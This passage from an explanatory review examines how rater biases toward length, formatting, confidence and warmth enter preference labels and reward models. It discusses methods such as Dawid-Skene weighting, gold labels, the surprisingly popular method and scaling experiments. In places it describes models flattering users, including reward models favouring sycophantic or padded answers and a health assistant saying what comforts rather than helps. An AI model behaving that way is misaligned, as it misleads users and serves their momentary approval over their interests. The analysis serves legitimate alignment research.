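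The Dawid-Skene method, which Kohli tried on AI judges, weights raters instead of removing them. It starts by guessing the correct label for each item, usually from the majority vote, and estimates each rater's accuracy against those guesses. It then gives more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, updates the guesses, and repeats these steps until the results settle.

On the panel above, the method's first guess is always the longer answer, so length-led raters seem 90% accurate and careful raters 58%. If each vote's weight is the log-odds that the rater is right, a length-led vote gets 2.20 and a careful vote gets 0.32, which gives each length-led rater nearly seven times the influence of a careful one. The weighted vote still favours the longer answer every time, so further rounds change nothing. If most of the raters were careful, the same method would give the careful raters more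 influence.

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that raters' errors are independent given the correct label. The careful raters on this panel agree with one another far more often than that assumption predicts, so a more elaborate model could be used to identify two camps, but not to determine from the votes which camp was right.

Checking raters against AI judges also cannot reveal a bias that the judges share with the raters. Yeh and colleagues compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight highly ranked reward models, which they treated as a gold standard. The scores from all eight models contradicted 7% of the labels, those from most models contradicted another 19%, and those from all eight matched 37%.

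Some of the labels that all eight reward models rejected were plainly mistakes. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, a rater had chosen an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. But these models also learn from preference data. If all eight favour agreeable answers as raters do, labels with that bias would be among the 37% that Yeh and colleagues would count as most reliable.

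Yeh and colleagues also cleaned the dataset automatically. A language model trained on the cleaned version won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so the result doesn't rule out a bias that GPT-4 shares.

Developers can also filter raters by how well their answers match their own earlier ones. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, so the less consistent raters leaned in one direction. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

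This doesn't show which group was right, since the prompts had no gold labels. Part of the difference could come from the measure, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. They also acknowledge that the filtering would miss a rater who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something else.

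### Why choices alone don't separate values from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines a more general version of the problem. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

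For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is easy to prove, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any values. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because this holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

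A rater who always picks the longer answer may value length or may overrate it. In principle, the rater could even value short answers and always choose the opposite of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, fails here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The explanation that people want exactly what they choose needs little more than a description of their choices. A realistic explanation must also specify each bias and its strength. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic explanation would have to include such details, so the explanation without biases is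 simpler.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a realistic explanation from one in which the person wants the opposite and acts against those wants. Reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer.

These arguments about simplicity are less secure than the first result. They assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely, and the claim that realistic explanations are complex is a conjecture with qualitative support. But the first result doesn't depend on them, and it alone shows that an observer needs some assumption about how people err.

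The Bradley-Terry model makes such an assumption by treating raters as noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to choose an answer the more they value it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong because it doesn't account for bias.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often reach the same conclusions. They think this is possible because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them would let an observer infer the rest from data.

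In reward modelling, a modest assumption can be enough to reveal a shared bias. If a developer accepts that two answers are equally good, then any consistent preference between them must be a bias. In the formula that split raters' log-odds into quality and length, the quality difference is zero for such a pair, so the developer can measure the weight on length directly from the choices. Biechy and colleagues' proof that choices can't reveal a fixed bias would no longer apply, because the developer has added information from outside the choices.

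How well this reply works depends on how widely people accept the assumption. Most people would accept that sounding confident doesn't make a false answer better. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even judgements about rationality vary. In one study they cite, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Developers and raters may disagree just as much about how much an answer should reassure a grieving user.

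### What can reveal a shared bias

Gold labels are the most direct check, and a developer may need very few. Suppose 50 comparisons have gold labels and the shorter answer is better in 20 of them. A rater who favors longer answers would typically get 2 of those 20 right, while a careful rater would get 18.

Gold labels require an independent way to check which answer is better. Lambert describes math problems with known solutions, and also instructions that a program can verify, such as a request for a poem whose sentences all begin with the letter g. But a bias measured on such tasks may be weaker or stronger on other tasks, since raters who can't verify an answer may rely more on how it sounds.

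Without knowing the right answer, developers can use matched pairs, which differ in only one attribute, to test whether that attribute affects raters. If a developer adds "I think" to one of two identical answers, any consistent preference must come from those words. But the developer has to suspect the attribute in advance and be able to change it alone. Length is hard to change alone, because extra words usually add information or repetition. Even then, the test shows only that the attribute affects raters, who may have a good reason to care about it. Developers can also use matched pairs to correct a reward.

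Ghafouri and colleagues' data included pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across all such pairs, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. This shows that some raters react to wording, but not that they react in the same direction, which a shared bias would require.

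Experts with more time can catch mistakes that ordinary raters miss. Hosking and colleagues, for example, found errors in assertive answers that crowdworkers had overlooked. But the experts must be less prone to the bias than the raters, and they need evidence that the raters lacked or ignored. A specialist who reads only the two answers may believe an invented court ruling as readily as anyone else. Experts can also have their own biases, and on questions of taste their verdict may be just another preference.

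Having experts review only the disputed comparisons saves money, but it misses the mistakes that raters agree on. With the two length-led raters, an expert who settled every disagreement correctly would raise the accuracy of the labels only from 58% to 67%, because the raters would still be wrong on 40% of the comparisons on which they had agreed. *WordNet-feelings* (2018), a project to identify words for human feelings, did recheck some agreed labels. Its annotators reviewed every word that both original annotators had marked as "not a feeling", because chance agreement was especially likely there.

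A fourth check asks raters to predict how others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes, probably because Philadelphia is large and famous. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, "no" was more popular than predicted. The method picks this "surprisingly popular" answer, which is correct here.

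In a simplified model of the question, 60% of people say yes in the real world, but 90% would if Philadelphia were the capital. People know both figures but not which world they are in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share, 60%, is lower than they predict, so the answer is no. Prelec and colleagues prove that, for ideal reasoners of this kind, the method finds the answer best supported by the available evidence. Asking people how confident they are isn't a reliable substitute. On the Philadelphia question, people who answered yes were about as confident as those who answered no.

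Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

The art results are the closest example of a shared bias. Most people assume that an unfamiliar artwork is unlikely to be expensive. This is sensible for one person, but a vote counts the same assumption once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of placing the price above $30,000, while the majority vote of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of the votes supported it.

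The same approach could work on a comparison between a short, correct answer and a long one that cites an invented ruling. Suppose 65% of raters choose the long answer and expect 85% of others to do the same. The remaining 35% have spotted the invention but expect 75% of others to miss it and choose the long answer. The average prediction for the long answer is 81.5%, well above the 65% who chose it, so the method picks the short one.

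This works only if some raters recognise the mistake and realise that others will make it. If nobody notices the invented ruling, the predictions contain no information about it. If raters underestimate how many people share their taste for length, the long answer would be surprisingly popular, and the method would reproduce the bias. People with a mistaken fringe belief may also expect to be outnumbered, which could make a wrong answer surprisingly popular.

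Prelec and colleagues didn't test their method on choices between AI answers. The preference-collection interfaces Lambert describes don't include a question about what other raters will choose. To try the method on preference data, a developer would have to add that question and collect new labels.

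## The case that the fault lies in the model and that more data reduces it

A reward model may favour long or vague answers because it was trained on too few comparisons, or too unbalanced a set, to learn what raters were responding to. It may then rely on features that are easier to measure. If so, the bias comes from the model rather than its raters, and more or better data would reduce it.

### How a model can favour length when raters don't

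Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of comparisons, and raters ignore length and choose the better answer 90% of the time. They then choose the longer answer in 74% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A reward model can learn to measure length from very little data, but it needs far more to learn to recognise a good answer about tax law. If it can measure only length, its best prediction is that raters will choose the longer of any two answers 74% of the time, even when the two are equally good and raters would split evenly.

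More data can correct this. Raters chose the shorter answer in 26% of comparisons, and to predict those choices better, the model has to find some other difference between the answers. Once it recognises quality as well as the raters do, length no longer helps, and its estimate of the chance that raters will choose the longer of two equally good answers falls to 50%. A model's reliance on length should therefore start high and fall as the data and the model grow, even if the raters don't change.

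### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues ran the largest test of this idea. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 800,000 comparisons from each of three forums, and Stack Exchange gave the best results on other kinds of data. They then paired replies to the same Stack Exchange question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which produced about 15 million comparisons. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these, using each comparison once, and tracked the models' loss on 12 test sets.

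| Type of test | Source of the right answer | Loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Test builders inserted factual errors or wrote polished answers that were off-topic or incomplete | Fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Checkable answers | Known solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general knowledge | Fell on every set for the largest model and on none for the smallest |
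| Subjective choices | Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Levelled off early or rose at all three sizes |

The tests with planted flaws are the best evidence that more data helps. A model that relies on polish or length should fail them, and the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same proportion. Accuracy reached about 90% on two of the three sets.

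The reward model could also be right where an individual rater was wrong. One Chatbot Arena prompt asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The user preferred an answer that claimed to prove this. The reward model gave a higher score to the other answer, which disproved the claim with a counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13).

The style results also fit this account. Wang and colleagues divided held-out forum comparisons by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter reply. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the first group and only 57% of the second. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of 256 answers from another language model.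 The chosen answers got shorter on average as training went on, and the largest reward model chose shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter one.

More data didn't help on the subjective tests. Wang and colleagues suspect that as their models became less sensitive to style, they became worse at predicting judges who still cared about it. After adjusting for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, which partly supports this explanation. But neither model's adjusted results improved with more data, which the researchers leave as an open question. They conclude that progress on subjective judgements depends less on scaling up forum data than on better ways to collect and model preferences.

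### The excess and the part in the labels

Wang and colleagues used the phi coefficient, a measure of correlation between two yes-or-no variables, to compare how much the models and the voters relied on style. If replies appear in random order, phi for length is twice the share of comparisons in which the longer reply wins, minus one. It is 0 if length makes no difference and 1 if the longer reply always wins.

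The models' reliance on style, as measured by phi, tended to fall with more data and larger models, but it consistently stayed above the level in the voters' labels. Wang and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the models over-relied on style.

The fall is good evidence of excess reliance early in training, but the remaining difference doesn't show that any excess was left. In the example above, the raters choose the longer answer 74% of the time, which gives a phi of 0.48. A model that recognises quality perfectly always predicts the better answer, which is the longer one in 80% of comparisons. Its phi is therefore 0.60, even though length has no influence on its scores. The raters' phi is lower because their random slips weaken the correlation between their choices and length.

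Now suppose raters do favour length, so that being longer multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 1.5. Everything else stays the same.

| Chance of choosing the longer of two equally good answers | Raters who ignore length | Raters who favour length |
|---|---|---|
| The raters themselves | 50% | 60% |
| Model that can measure only length | 74% | 77% |
| Model that also recognises quality | 50% | 60% |

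More data moves the model from the second row to the third. For the raters who favour length, this removes an excess of 17 percentage points and leaves 10 points that come from the labels. The earlier derivation for unlimited data implies that no number of further comparisons from these raters would remove those 10 points. Testing the model on the raters' held-out choices wouldn't reveal those points either.

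The remaining preference in this example wouldn't show up in phi for the model's predictions. It is too weak to outweigh a difference in quality, so the model still predicts that the better answer will win every comparison, and phi stays at 0.60. But optimization at β = 10 would amplify the preference, and a model that initially wrote two equally good answers equally often would end up writing the longer one 98% of the time.

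This limits what the forum experiment can show about voters. A reply that attracts votes may be longer because its author put more effort into it, as Wang and colleagues suggest, and we can't tell from the votes alone how much of its advantage it deserves. The tests with planted flaws show that the models got better at detecting errors, but not that they stopped favoring the longer of two equally good answers.

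### Pairs that differ in one attribute

A more direct way to look for excess reliance is to give people and reward models the same pairs of answers, varying one attribute at a time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the attribute, then rewrote the result to remove the attribute. The researchers compared the second rewrite with the first instead of the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both.

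Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models trained on the same public dataset also scored the pairs. On average, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for list formatting. The researchers also measured the correlation between having more of an attribute and being preferred. Averaged over the five attributes, it was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so people on the whole slightly disliked what the model rewarded.

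A model that had copied these people's preferences wouldn't have a correlation of the opposite sign. But the 39.4% overstates the difference, because it includes disagreement about individual pairs as well as any consistent preference. On sycophancy, the reward models and the human majority favoured the flattering version at similar rates but disagreed on about 40% of pairs. When people are almost evenly divided, the majority of three votes depends partly on who happened to vote.

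The models' training labels also didn't come from the people who judged the pairs, so some of the difference could come from the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time, and jargon correlated more positively with winning there than in the new judgements. The results for vagueness are stronger evidence that the models are at fault. Vagueness had about the same correlation with winning in the training labels as in the new judgements, but the reward models chose the vague version far more often than people did.

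List formatting shows how a model can look much more biased than its labels without exaggerating their preference. When only one answer in a training comparison was structured, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time, while the models scored the list version higher in 89.5% of matched pairs. A 65.5% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64, and a model that learned exactly that gap and applied it everywhere would score the list higher in every otherwise identical pair. People favoured lists in the matched pairs about as often as the models did, so the preference wasn't unique to the models. Training a language model on the reward can amplify such a preference further, as happened with length in earlier work that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites.

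### A few hundred biased comparisons

A small number of labels can have a large effect if nothing else in the data contradicts them. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took the UltraFeedback dataset and deleted every comparison that contained the format they wanted to study, either bold text or lists. They then added pairs of the same answer with and without the format, and labelled the formatted version as better. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in format.

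| Biased comparisons added | Formatted version preferred, bold | Formatted version preferred, lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The 0.7% of the data that made the model prefer bold text 88% of the time was only a few hundred comparisons. But these were the only comparisons that gave any evidence about bold text, and all of them favoured it. Adding a million comparisons without bold text would reduce the share that contain it almost to zero, but would provide no direct evidence that bold text doesn't matter. To correct the preference, a developer would need comparisons in which the plain answer wins.

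This supports the claim that unbalanced data causes bias, but it doesn't show a model developing a preference that was absent from its data, since the researchers put the bias in the labels. The 57.5% preference for bold text before they added any biased comparisons is a better candidate for such a preference, because the model had no formatted examples to learn it from. With only 200 test pairs, though, that figure is barely distinguishable from 50%.

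When Zhang and colleagues left the formatted answers in the dataset, the reward model preferred bold text in 89% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. Deleting every comparison with either format brought both figures close to 50%. It also removed 57% of the data and lowered the reward model's accuracy in all four categories of a standard benchmark, including from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult chat questions. Discarding unbalanced data can therefore remove much of what a model would have learned about quality.

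### Experiments that vary the amount of data

A reward model gets some of its preferences from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical comparisons. They then had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love".

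The raters couldn't have caused this difference, because both models had the same labels. Christian and colleagues repeated the training with about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons. The gap narrowed as the data grew, but the two families came close together only at roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. A large gap also remained between public Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method may have helped preserve it.

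This is good evidence that more data can reduce a bias that comes from the learner. But as two models converge, they move towards the preferences recorded in the labels. If the raters undervalued individual achievement, both models would learn to undervalue it too, and the shrinking gap between them would look like progress.

A direct test of the argument about raters would train reward models on increasing numbers of labels from one group, with the answers' quality held fixed, and compare each model's weight on length with the weight in the group's own choices. Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data but had no independent measure of quality, and Christian and colleagues studied a preference that didn't come from raters. No published experiment appears to combine the two parts of the test.

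### Scale with curation

Defenders of this view can reply that the quality of the data matters as well as the amount. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public sources, and used people and language models to select 26 million of them. In tests on an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons didn't improve on a model trained on the small starting set. Adding more checked comparisons did raise scores, and a model trained on about 290,000 of them beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

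The new models were also much harder to mislead with style. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can judge substance under different styles, and in its hard setting the wrong answer has the more elaborate presentation. An earlier reward model from the same team, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was right 49.3% of the time in this setting, while a new one built on the same Llama model was right 86.5% of the time. Model size mattered too, since Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored only 57.8% and 67.8% after training on the same 26 million comparisons. We would expect this if smaller models are worse at recognising quality and rely more on presentation.

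But the curation changed the labels as well as adding to them. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check three similar sets of comparisons. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, from 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had a description of the task and guidelines for judging it, and 3.2 points when they also had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run before judging it. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing how people rated, by giving them better evidence and instructions.

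Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on many of the comparisons they had discarded and added these comparisons to the training data. This raised accuracy in the hard setting from 86.5% to 93.5%, so many of the original labels were probably wrong. The gain doesn't show whether the errors came from a shared bias, because correcting random errors would also help.

Much of the checking relied on reward models and AI judges, which can't remove a bias they share with the labels. Wang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used an existing reward model to filter forum votes. A new model trained only on the comparisons the filter rejected chose the right answer on just 16% to 20% of a standard benchmark, almost the reverse of a model trained on the accepted ones. The researchers concluded that filtering makes the data conform to the filter's judgement, and argued that votes that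 look like noise may reflect what people really prefer.

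## The case that some of the supposed bias is real preference

Raters may choose longer or warmer answers because those answers serve them better. If so, this tendency isn't an error, and collecting more comparisons gives a better estimate of something the developer wants to know.

Longer answers often say more, and someone who writes to a chatbot about a death in the family may want warmth as much as information. Calling a feature of an answer spurious also requires a standard, and in most of this research the standard comes from the researchers rather than the raters. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) used a reward model trained on HH-RLHF to score 4,000 answers, and longer ones tended to score higher. The paper concludes that this contradicts human intent, because length alone shouldn't determine how helpful or harmless an answer is. Few people would dispute that principle, but a correlation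 doesn't show that length alone determined the scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a preference for length or style with a preference for "true quality", which assumes that quality includes neither.

### Prompts that call for a longer answer

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) train a reward model whose scores correlate as little as possible with length, but they acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length. People often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and users sometimes ask for more detail.

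In the test data, raters chose the longer answer in 58% of comparisons. If the raters were right every time, a reward model that picked the longer answer exactly half the time would be wrong on at least 8% of comparisons. Completely removing the correlation between length and reward is therefore safe only if longer answers are no better on average.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that how much length should count depends on the prompt. A user who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" usually wants a full answer, while one who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct one. If so, b in the formula for raters' log-odds would vary from prompt to prompt, and part of it would belong in the reward. Bu and colleagues also found that the correlation between people's ratings and length differed between Reddit forums, such as those on baking and legal advice.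 This suggests that voters don't simply reward length everywhere, although the forums may also differ in how much their answers vary in length.

Their main test is weaker evidence that raters are right to want longer answers. They split comparisons from WebGPT into "length-sensitive" ones, where raters had chosen the longer answer, and "length-neutral" ones, where raters had chosen the shorter. An ordinary reward model got 19% of the length-sensitive comparisons wrong, while two models designed to ignore length got 44% and 45% wrong. But if a rater had chosen a padded answer by mistake, that comparison would still count as length-sensitive, and a reward model that correctly preferred the shorter answer would be marked wrong. The test shows that the models designed to ignore length predict these raters' choices less well, but it doesn't show whether those choices were good.

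### Desirability and information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that length affects judges mainly because longer answers contain more information. They split the quality that a judge e sees in an answer z to an instruction x into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

D is the answer's desirability, the probability that the judge will accept it. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition does not depend on length. H is the answer's information mass, the amount of information it contains. Hu and colleagues measure this with conditional entropy, which reflects how much information the answer adds to the instruction.

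One experiment tested the effect of desirability by comparing GPT-4's ordinary answers to 805 instructions with versions that had similar information mass. GPT-4 also judged the answers. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and these repeated answers lost more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones, as did illogical or toxic answers. Asking for sound reasoning raised the win rate.

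To test information mass, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers. The detailed answers did best and the concise ones worst. The researchers repeated these comparisons with 25 technology workers who knew language models well. A 50% win rate would mean no preference.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate against ordinary answers, GPT-4 as judge | Win rate against ordinary answers, people as judges | Win rate against answers of similar length, people as judges |
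|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

The 25 specialists judged the concise answers even less favorably than GPT-4 did, so the preference for detail isn't unique to an AI judge. Ordinary users may not share the specialists' preference, though.

The last column compares each answer with one from the same 200-word band. Hu and colleagues consider this a fairer test, because a model can't win it just by writing more. The detailed answers' lead over an even split falls from 11.6 points to 6.0. But a long reference answer also contains more information than a short one. Matching lengths therefore removes any advantage from information as well as any from length itself, so the smaller lead doesn't show which one people had been rewarding.

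Answers with more information didn't always win. When GPT-4 wrote answers of set lengths, those of 600 to 800 words beat its ordinary answers 71% of the time. Those of 800 to 1,000 words had more information mass but won 67% of the time. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, though a difference this small could be chance. In one example, a user asked whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

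The tests give good reason to think that judges reward more than word count. They don't show that the judges are right, because Hu and colleagues define both parts of quality from the judge's point of view. If a confident tone leads a judge to accept a false answer, the tone has raised the answer's desirability by that definition. The formula also adds a probability to an entropy without estimating how much weight each deserves, so a developer can't use it to work out how much of the preference for length comes from information.

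### Confounder or mediator

Whether a developer should adjust for length depends on why longer answers win. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, illustrate this with the finding that countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates. A third factor, such as national wealth, may explain both.

Length can accompany quality in the same way. Suppose an experienced baker correctly explains why a loaf didn't rise and adds a story about her first bakery, while a beginner writes two lines and gets the cause wrong. The baker's experience made her answer both longer and better. Length then confounds estimates of what raters value, because a reward model may learn to reward the extra words when raters chose the answer for its correct diagnosis. The reader would lose nothing if the story were cut, so the developer should hold length constant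 when estimating the value of a correct diagnosis.

Length can also be a mediator, an intermediate step in how detail helps the reader. Suppose a user asks how to reset a router, and the fuller of two answers explains how to save the settings first. Including that step takes more words. If the developer compares only answers of equal length, the fuller answer has to leave something else out to make room for it, and the benefit of the extra step disappears from the comparison.

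The longer answer might win 70% of the time in both examples, so the developer can't tell from the win rate alone which case applies, but can find out by editing the answers. Deleting the baker's story should leave her win rate about the same, while deleting the extra step from the router instructions should lower their win rate.

Raters may also reward length for its own sake, and Kim and colleagues try to isolate this effect. They diagnose length bias when a reward model prefers the longer of two answers even though its content is the same or worse. They count content as the same if both answers convey the same meaning, even if they differ in tone, redundancy or structure.

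Counting only new meaning as content is a sensible way to judge padding, but the researchers chose that definition. Repeating a safety warning adds no new meaning, yet it may stop a reader from missing it. The definition also excludes tone, so a warmer message with the same meaning can't count as better. Someone who believes that warmth helps a grieving reader would reject the definition before looking at any data.

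### Whether the labels record a preference at all

The defence of raters assumes that they had a preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues question this, drawing on sixty years of research into how people answer surveys. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

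Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. Only one seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view, and in the other four the rater seemed to have misread or misunderstood the task. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the figures don't show what share of all labels reflects no real preference.

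For the harm ratings in PluriHarms, they used a broader measure:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

Three AI models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed. They calculated the ratio for each theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts. If a rater's scores on privacy have a variance of 200, and random sets of the same size from that rater's scores have an average variance of 400, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means the theme made little difference to how much the scores varied.

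The 13-point gap between more and less consistent raters and the 18.6% of prompts whose majority verdict changed both come from this measure, and both need qualification. Ghafouri and colleagues write that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the difference between the more and less consistent halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

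To count changed verdicts, they repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only the more consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of only the less consistent raters did so on 11. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, filtering out inconsistent raters changed fewer verdicts than that percentage suggests.

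A high ratio can also reflect good judgement rather than inconsistency. One privacy prompt might ask for a shop's address and another for a way to track a former partner. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 will have a higher variance within the theme than one who scores both 80. Even so, the average ratio was significantly below 1, so most raters' scores had some structure.

Raters who have no settled preference and click at random add noise that averages out with more data, but those who fall back on whatever difference is easiest to see, such as length, add to a shared bias. Neither dataset shows how often this happens in comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task than answering the survey questions they cite, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

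### Which standard makes an attribute spurious

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and when questions are reworded, predict what people do, and fit their related attitudes. A lasting taste for long answers could pass all these tests and so be a real preference, but acting on it might still not benefit the rater.

A preference for a confident false statement is the easiest kind to classify as bias, because the facts provide a standard independent of the rater's choice. The developer doesn't have to impose this standard on anyone. A rater who sincerely preferred an answer because it cited a court ruling would presumably change their mind on learning that the ruling was invented, so the choice fails by the rater's own standard.

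Tone and length often have no such standard, though some prompts supply one:

| What raters reward | Possible standard |
|---|---|
| A confident tone in a false answer | The facts |
| Extra steps in a set of instructions | Whether readers complete the task |
| Three paragraphs when the user asked for one sentence | The user's request |
| Warmth towards someone who is grieving | The person's own view, now or later |

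Without an agreed standard, raters may apply different ones. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If a developer asks only for the more helpful answer, a rater who chooses the warmer one hasn't made a mistake. The developer can still reward something else, but should describe this as choosing a standard, not correcting an error.

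Strong optimization can exaggerate even a preference that belongs in the reward. In Hu and colleagues' comparisons, people preferred the ordinary answer to the detailed one 38% of the time, but a model trained hard on a reward that favoured detail equally on every prompt would almost never give the ordinary answer.

### Telling liking from benefit

Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Users like sycophantic advice, which suggests that immediate ratings can't separate comforting answers from helpful ones. To tell them apart, a developer would need to measure what happens after the user reads the answer.

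For practical questions, the developer could randomly give users a short or a detailed answer, ask how much they like it, and record whether they complete the task. If users like the detailed answer more but complete the task no more often, the extra length has pleased them without helping them. If they do complete it more often, the preference for detail has some justification, although the developer should also count the time they spent reading. Such tests need many users. If 70% succeed with the short answer and 75% with the detailed one, the developer needs about 1,250 people per answer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

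Delayed ratings suit advice that has no clear end point. A user who liked an answer about a quarrel with a friend could rate it again a few weeks later, after acting on it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different check for important datasets, in which the same annotators rate 20% to 30% of the items again after one or two weeks. Their check tests whether an opinion is stable, while a rating from someone who has followed the advice also reflects its results. Delayed ratings won't catch every error, since a user who believed a false claim may never learn that it was false. A message of condolence involves no task to complete, and how the person feels about it later may be the best evidence available.

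## Changing who does the rating

A developer who considers a preference mistaken can try to keep it out of the labels by recruiting different raters or preparing them better. How well recruitment works depends on how much the bias varies between people.

### Common and personal parts of a bias

Rater j's bias towards an attribute such as length can be split into two parts:

$$b_j = \bar{b} + u_j$$

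The common part, b̄, is the average bias in the population the developer recruits from. The personal part, u, is this rater's bias minus that average, so it averages to zero over the population.

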